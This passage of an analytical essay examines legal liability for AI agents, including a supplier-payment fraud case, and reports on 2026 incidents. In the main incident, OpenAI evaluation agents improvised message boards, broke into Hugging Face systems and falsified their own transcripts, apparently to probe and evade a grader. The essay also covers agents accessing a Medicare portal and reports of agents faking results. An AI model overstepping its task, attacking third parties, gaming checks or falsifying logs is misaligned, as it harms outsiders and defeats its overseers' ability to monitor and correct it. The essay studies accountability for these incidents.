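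To prove a breach, the firm must show what a careful operator would have done differently, such as marking numbers from web pages as unverified, because one false answer does not prove carelessness. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement sets a higher standard for agents with special skills. This suggests that the standard would be higher for an agent sold specifically to find supplier details than for a general assistant. He also warns that large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe.

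Foreseeability is often the weakest point in legal claims about agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction. Yao cites a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, rather than the specific failure. That would work well here, because fraudsters have sent companies false bank details for years, and a search company that supplies such details should expect some of them to be planted. Yao accepts that this approach can establish a duty, but says it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

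The search company would certainly argue for that division of fault, since the firm's own checking agent missed the error. If a court put half the fault on the firm, it would cut the firm's claim to 20,000 euros.

The search company might also argue that its agent chose the web page by itself. This argument could help the company if courts applied the rules for human agents unchanged, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control. Kolt quotes the objection that operators could then escape liability by failing to control their programs. He prefers another rule in the Restatement, under which principals are liable for their own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He would choose among several defendants by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it.

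### The developers of the agent and the model

In a product-liability claim against a developer, the claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link, not carelessness. In the United States, however, the law is unsettled on whether software is a product or a service. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that product liability for AI software will be robust, since vendors have long been able to disclaim liability. American courts also generally refuse product-liability claims for purely financial loss, so the firm's claim would probably fail before anyone examined the software.

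If the claim could proceed, the firm would have a reasonable case against the agent's developer. The obvious safer design for a payment program is to accept only the reply from the bank's register, rather than another agent's statement that a number is "verified". The developer would answer that the firm chose how to configure the check.

The case against the model's developer is weaker. The firm would have to show that the model caused the missed check, rather than the prompt, the tools or a message from the planning agent. By the time of the trial, the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. A system card that reports a tendency to claim unperformed checks would help both sides, because it proves that the developer knew of the problem and warned its customers. The claimants in *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, an American lawsuit that Yao mentions, tried to hold an upstream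 supplier liable by suing Google as a technology provider, along with the company that ran the chatbot.

### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that only gave information. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to a company whose agent makes a promise.

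In March 2026, a US judge temporarily ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from using Amazon's site, in a case about unauthorised access to computers. Desai and Riedl note that the agent had concealed what it was. The order was preliminary and did not decide the case, but it suggests that a company cannot avoid a website's objections by having software act for it.

There seems to be no published judgment yet that divides a loss among the operators of several agents, so any prediction about the outcome of the payment case relies on analogies.

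### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from using the defence that the system caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The ban is narrow. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, and the committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with this defence. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system's part in causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The committee was analysing an earlier text, and the final law adds a clause that expressly allows evidence on all three.

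In a Californian court, then, the search company could not argue that, because its agent picked the page, the company did not cause the loss. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular fraud, or that the firm's missed check was the larger fault. A judge will sometimes struggle to separate the argument about foreseeability from the one the company cannot make, because evidence that an agent behaved unforeseeably resembles evidence that it acted by itself.

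### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties before any harm occurs. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Manage risks, test the system and write instructions | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
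| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

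These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

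Even then, an agent that only pays suppliers would not be on the list, so the Act's logging duty would not help the firm. Where the duty does apply, keeping logs for six months is too short, because claimants often have years to sue and a deployer could lawfully delete the decisive log before it hears of the claim. The Act also contains no right to compensation.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a producer can be liable for a defect that arises when the system learns after its release, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. A model developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

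None of this would help the firm recover the 40,000 euros, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. A family might have a claim, however, if a home assistant deleted their photographs.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims like the firm's easier to prove. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves negligence to each member state's law.

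### When nobody can separate the causes

In civil cases the claimant normally has the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This rule may decide many cases involving agents. Solozobov compared four kinds of decision system by whether they would supply six types of evidence about a decision. A system that follows fixed rules supplied five of the six by design, whereas a system of agents supplied none in full. Solozobov analysed the systems on paper and did not test them, but if the result is even roughly right, whoever has to prove what happened inside an agent system will often fail.

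Suppose the firm had used two search companies, and both had carelessly returned false account numbers. The firm paid one of the accounts but has lost the record of which company supplied that number. Each company is 50% likely to have caused the loss, which is not "more likely than not", so under the ordinary rule the firm recovers nothing from either.

The Supreme Court of California faced the same problem in *Summers v. Tice* in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion, who was hit in the eye and could not prove whose shot it was. The court shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. The same approach would suit the two search companies, which hold the logs that could clear them. This approach works only if the claimant can prove that both were careless and has sued everyone who might have caused the harm.

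In the original payment case, the loss would not have happened without both the false number and the missed check, so the problem is how to divide it among the parties. Many legal systems let the claimant collect the defendants' combined share from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. Say a court puts 50% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the search company and 20% on the agent's developer. The firm bears half the loss itself. If the developer is bankrupt, the firm can collect the remaining 20,000 euros from the search company, which may never recover the developer's share. Courts set these percentages by judgment and do not need the degrees of responsibility that computer scientists calculate.

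Rules about withheld or lost evidence can matter just as much. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant does not disclose evidence as ordered. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. US federal courts are less generous to claimants when electronic records are lost. A judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them, so a company that routinely deletes its agents' logs every month is fairly safe until it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

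There is a good case for placing the burden on whichever company controlled the agent and could have kept the log. This would give that company a reason to keep records, which the ordinary rule does not. But it would be unfair to a small deployer whose supplier refuses to share its records, so the burden should fall on whoever controls the evidence rather than automatically on whoever the claimant sued first.

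### The manager who clicked "approve"

All the companies have an interest in blaming the finance manager. She approved the account number two minutes before the transfer, and her name is in the log.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

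In a much-debated case from 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, so the criminal case dealt with only part of the explanation for the death.

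Not everyone who relies on a machine should be excused. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. They had the time, training and sources to check, and the court rightly held them to their duty to do so.

Whether the manager is more like those lawyers or more like a crumple zone depends on facts that the log may not contain. These include whether her screen showed where the number came from or only the word "verified", whether she approved five payments that day or 300, and whether she could have held the payment without a reprimand. Solozobov notes that a record of human review does not by itself show whether the decision was real or ceremonial. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, much of the literature calls for human oversight without stating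 who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. A firm that leaves these questions open has probably created a crumple zone, even if unintentionally.

In a civil case, the firm would usually be liable for its employee's mistake, so the manager is more likely to lose her job than to have to pay 40,000 euros. The search company can still present her click as a second missed check and ask the court to assign more of the fault to the firm.

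### Five proposals

Yao thinks existing tort law can assign responsibility for what agents do. Courts already divide responsibility among employers, contractors and professionals by asking who controlled the work, who relied on whom and when someone departed from the task. Yao would ask the same questions about agents and use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the authorised task. The main advantage of this approach is that courts can apply it now. But Yao's categories describe one person working with one system, while in the payment case several agents exchange messages and no single log covers them all.

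Desai and Riedl also expect existing governance, combined with better engineering, to meet most of the demands. They oppose applying agency law directly to software and instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, such as disloyalty. For example, an agent told to buy a record player for under 450 dollars might pay 350, although another shop sells the same model for 300, because its developer has a deal with the more expensive shop. The agent would have cheated its user while following instructions. Desai and Riedl would therefore train agents to be loyal as well as helpful. They are less convincing when they call training in human values a strong barrier to rogue agents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without a malicious user telling them to.

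Other scholars want strict or vicarious liability, under which a company pays for its agents' errors even if it was careful. Kolt cites Lior, who compares AI systems to employees, and Mihailis Diamantis, who proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability. The best argument for this approach is that an employer who would have to pay for a clerk's careless mistake should not escape liability by replacing the clerk with software. But an employer answers for an employee's wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the law would first have to define what counts as a wrong by an agent. Strict liability avoids that problem but can be out of proportion to the price of the service. A search company that charges 50 cents for a lookup could owe 40,000 euros for one error, and would have to raise its prices, buy insurance or stop offering bank details. Some of these changes would be healthy,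 but Yao warns that unpredictable liability may also discourage useful products or drive companies to more lenient jurisdictions.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent harm instead of compensating for it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal, which is that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the principal. Agency law has always assumed that a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal orders. An accountant told to falsify the books can refuse, and may go to prison if she doesn't. A perfectly obedient program would never refuse, which would remove this obstacle to breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

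The main objection is that many laws do not fit agents well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that conduct that is harmless in a person may do damage when many fast agents do it at once. The proposal also does not help in the payment case, where the money disappeared without any agent needing to break a law. It is far better suited to cases where an owner orders an agent to commit fraud.

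The last proposal is to give agents a limited legal personality, as the law does for companies. Desai and Riedl quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argued in 2011 that denying agents this status would achieve nothing once they hold significant executive power. The case is strongest for an agent with no identifiable owner, because a victim could claim against any assets or insurance the agent was required to hold. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that AI is currently mere property with no rights or duties. The paper proposes keeping that status and using a narrower legal fiction to trace culpability through an AI system.

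Desai and Riedl warn that companies would use agents' legal personality to limit their own liability, and they see Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an early sign of this. If the search agent were a legal person with 500 euros to its name, the firm could win its case and recover only 500 euros. A legislature could require enough capital or insurance to cover likely claims, but someone would then have to estimate those claims and pay for the cover. When an agent has an owner, it is simpler to make the owner buy the insurance.

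## Agent incidents of 2026 as tests of accountability

In the payment case, the firm knows from the start which companies' agents took part. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, didn't know whose agents were involved when intruders broke into its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system of autonomous agents had run the attack from end to end, but the company didn't know which model powered them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know they were its own.

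### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the results of an outside inquiry. The first two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. Together with Hugging Face's disclosure, the two reports give this sequence:

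| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI system. An OpenAI team sees an agent doing so. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents are using an improvised message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI takes the affected system offline, replaces it and adds restrictions. |
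| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved. It informs Hugging Face. |
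| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By then Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events, which showed in detail what the intruders had done but had not led it to OpenAI. An agent card would not have helped, because agents that are supposed to stay inside a test have no reason to present one to outsiders.

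Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later, on a replacement system. The greater failure was in passing on information. Responders had seen the message board in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. By Thompson's standard, those leaders may still be responsible if they should have known.

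The two reports also make it easier to blame junior staff than senior staff. The advice of 27 June came from on-call responders. The approval to restart the evaluations on 7 July probably mattered more, but Wijk and colleagues attribute it only to "OpenAI".

### What records the investigators had

OpenAI invited the three investigators to its offices three times between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' raw reasoning. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments, which the investigators assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. These came from about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started and meant to keep apart.

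At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but they could not find most of the writers. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely writer of six more.

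An account-taker can use this test whenever an account-giver chooses the evidence and there is a second record to sample from. Here the larger set changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the command recorded for a tool call was not the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

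OpenAI states in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless graders and monitors read a different record or OpenAI did not count the experiments. The investigators could not ask about this before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report.

### Participants and bystanders

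Using the message board broke the evaluation's rules, but attacking Hugging Face was a separate act. To distinguish the two, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all the transcripts and mark each agent that attacked Hugging Face or did work clearly meant to help the attack. It marked about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

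The figure of 700 is an estimate because no person reviewed every run. When the same model searched for falsified tool calls, it missed some that the investigators already knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, while an internal research model powered nearly all the others. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

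The count also gives the same weight to an agent that did a little preparatory work as to one that directed others. It adequately describes the scale of the attack, but judging any one agent would require the kind of grading that Du and Chen propose. The evidence for such grading exists, because the investigators could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it. They did not have to rely on the names that agents used on the board, which could mislead, as when one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July. In response, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, although one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

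Agents on the board also developed rules, such as the right to place a hold on shared work or to veto a proposal. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account the agents had no right to use. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The second agent thus enforced a norm against the first while both were probably taking part in a far more serious violation. An institution that agents build for themselves may keep order among them without protecting anyone else.

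Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some regarded reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A reporting channel would be easy to add to future evaluations, though these agents did not look for one.

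### Two accounts of the motive

In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, agents must show that they can exploit a specified flaw in a program. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to both reports, agents with impossible tasks were looking for ways to cheat.

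Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were trying to learn how the automated grader worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers improperly. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. A model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

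Both accounts are compatible with a Hugging Face employee's statement to Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but they suggest different remedies. If the agents were trying to find solutions, OpenAI could hide the solutions better and stop setting tasks that have none. If they were trying to get past a check on their conduct, each new check may give them something else to defeat. The evidence favours the investigators' version, because the agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, which makes little sense if they were only trying to find solutions.

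OpenAI had not set up a grader that read transcripts, and according to Wijk and colleagues, agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator who looked only at how the evaluation actually worked would have found no reason for the attack, but the agents had stated one in their written reasoning, which OpenAI had kept.

### What the inquiry could not establish

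OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' conduct far better than OpenAI's.

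The investigation also left some questions within its scope open. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away, which was a sensible safety measure. As a result, the investigators could not test, for example, whether the model would still look for the message board when given a solvable task.

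OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions but admit that, when making judgement calls during drafting and redaction, they had in mind that a harsh process might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. Any investigator who depends on invitations has this worry, and a legal right of access would remove it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

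### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files in June on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access had been discovered in August, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

At least two months therefore passed between the event and the notice. The accountability process could not begin during that time because the government had no reason to ask for an account. A legal reporting deadline might have shortened only the last part of the delay. The 72-hour limit in the Illinois law, for instance, would have started only with the discovery in August. To shorten the delay between June and August, a law would have to require developers to look for such events, such as by regularly searching their agents' logs for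 access to systems outside the task.

Delay also weakens the debate that follows. If a committee asks in October which files an agent opened in June, either side may already have deleted the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies compared records within ten days of the attack's start.

Unlike an invited investigator, parliament can choose its questions without the company's permission, and in this respect it is better placed to hold the company to account. But members of parliament at a hearing can usually check an answer only against other testimony, whereas three researchers with 1,300 transcripts could check it against the evidence. A committee could have both advantages if it appointed technical investigators and asked for the records before calling witnesses.

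### When an outside evaluator runs the test

OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and ran the evaluation, so it could not blame another company for the test's setup. Responsibility was more widely shared in the misconfigured tests that involved Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI called those incidents, and others involving the UK's AI Security Institute, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

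Two incidents can have a common cause, such as a tendency in the models, even if neither led to the other. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Investigators who examine one incident at a time can miss such a pattern, just as they can miss a flaw shared by five voting agents.

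When a misconfigured test lets an agent reach real systems, the developer and the evaluator can each accurately point to the other's part. The developer can say that the test had a faulty boundary, and the evaluator can say that the model went beyond its task. As in the payment case, fault depends on who had which duty. Here, the duty that matters is confirming before the test begins that the agent cannot reach real systems, and the two companies should assign it in their contract. The organisation whose systems the agent reaches has no contract with either company, so it should be able to demand an explanation from both.

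### Who has passed judgment

Of the three cases, the Hugging Face attack has by far the fullest public account, but the outside investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI, and the company judged itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as of security.

OpenAI also chose most of the remedies. It shut down the evaluation, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and tightened network controls around its experiments. Based on preliminary experiments, it says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Checking OpenAI's remedies was outside the investigators' scope, so the guarantee of non-repetition to Hugging Face and the public rests mainly on the company's word.

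Public authorities can go further. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could lead to a prosecution, but criminal liability usually requires intent, and the people who started the evaluation did not intend the attack. The US Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry and can compel a company to hand over documents, so it could investigate who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew about the message board. The commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law, which only indirectly covers how a laboratory runs its experiments. But it has long treated careless data security as an unfair practice, and a decision to resume tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system could be unfair on the same grounds.
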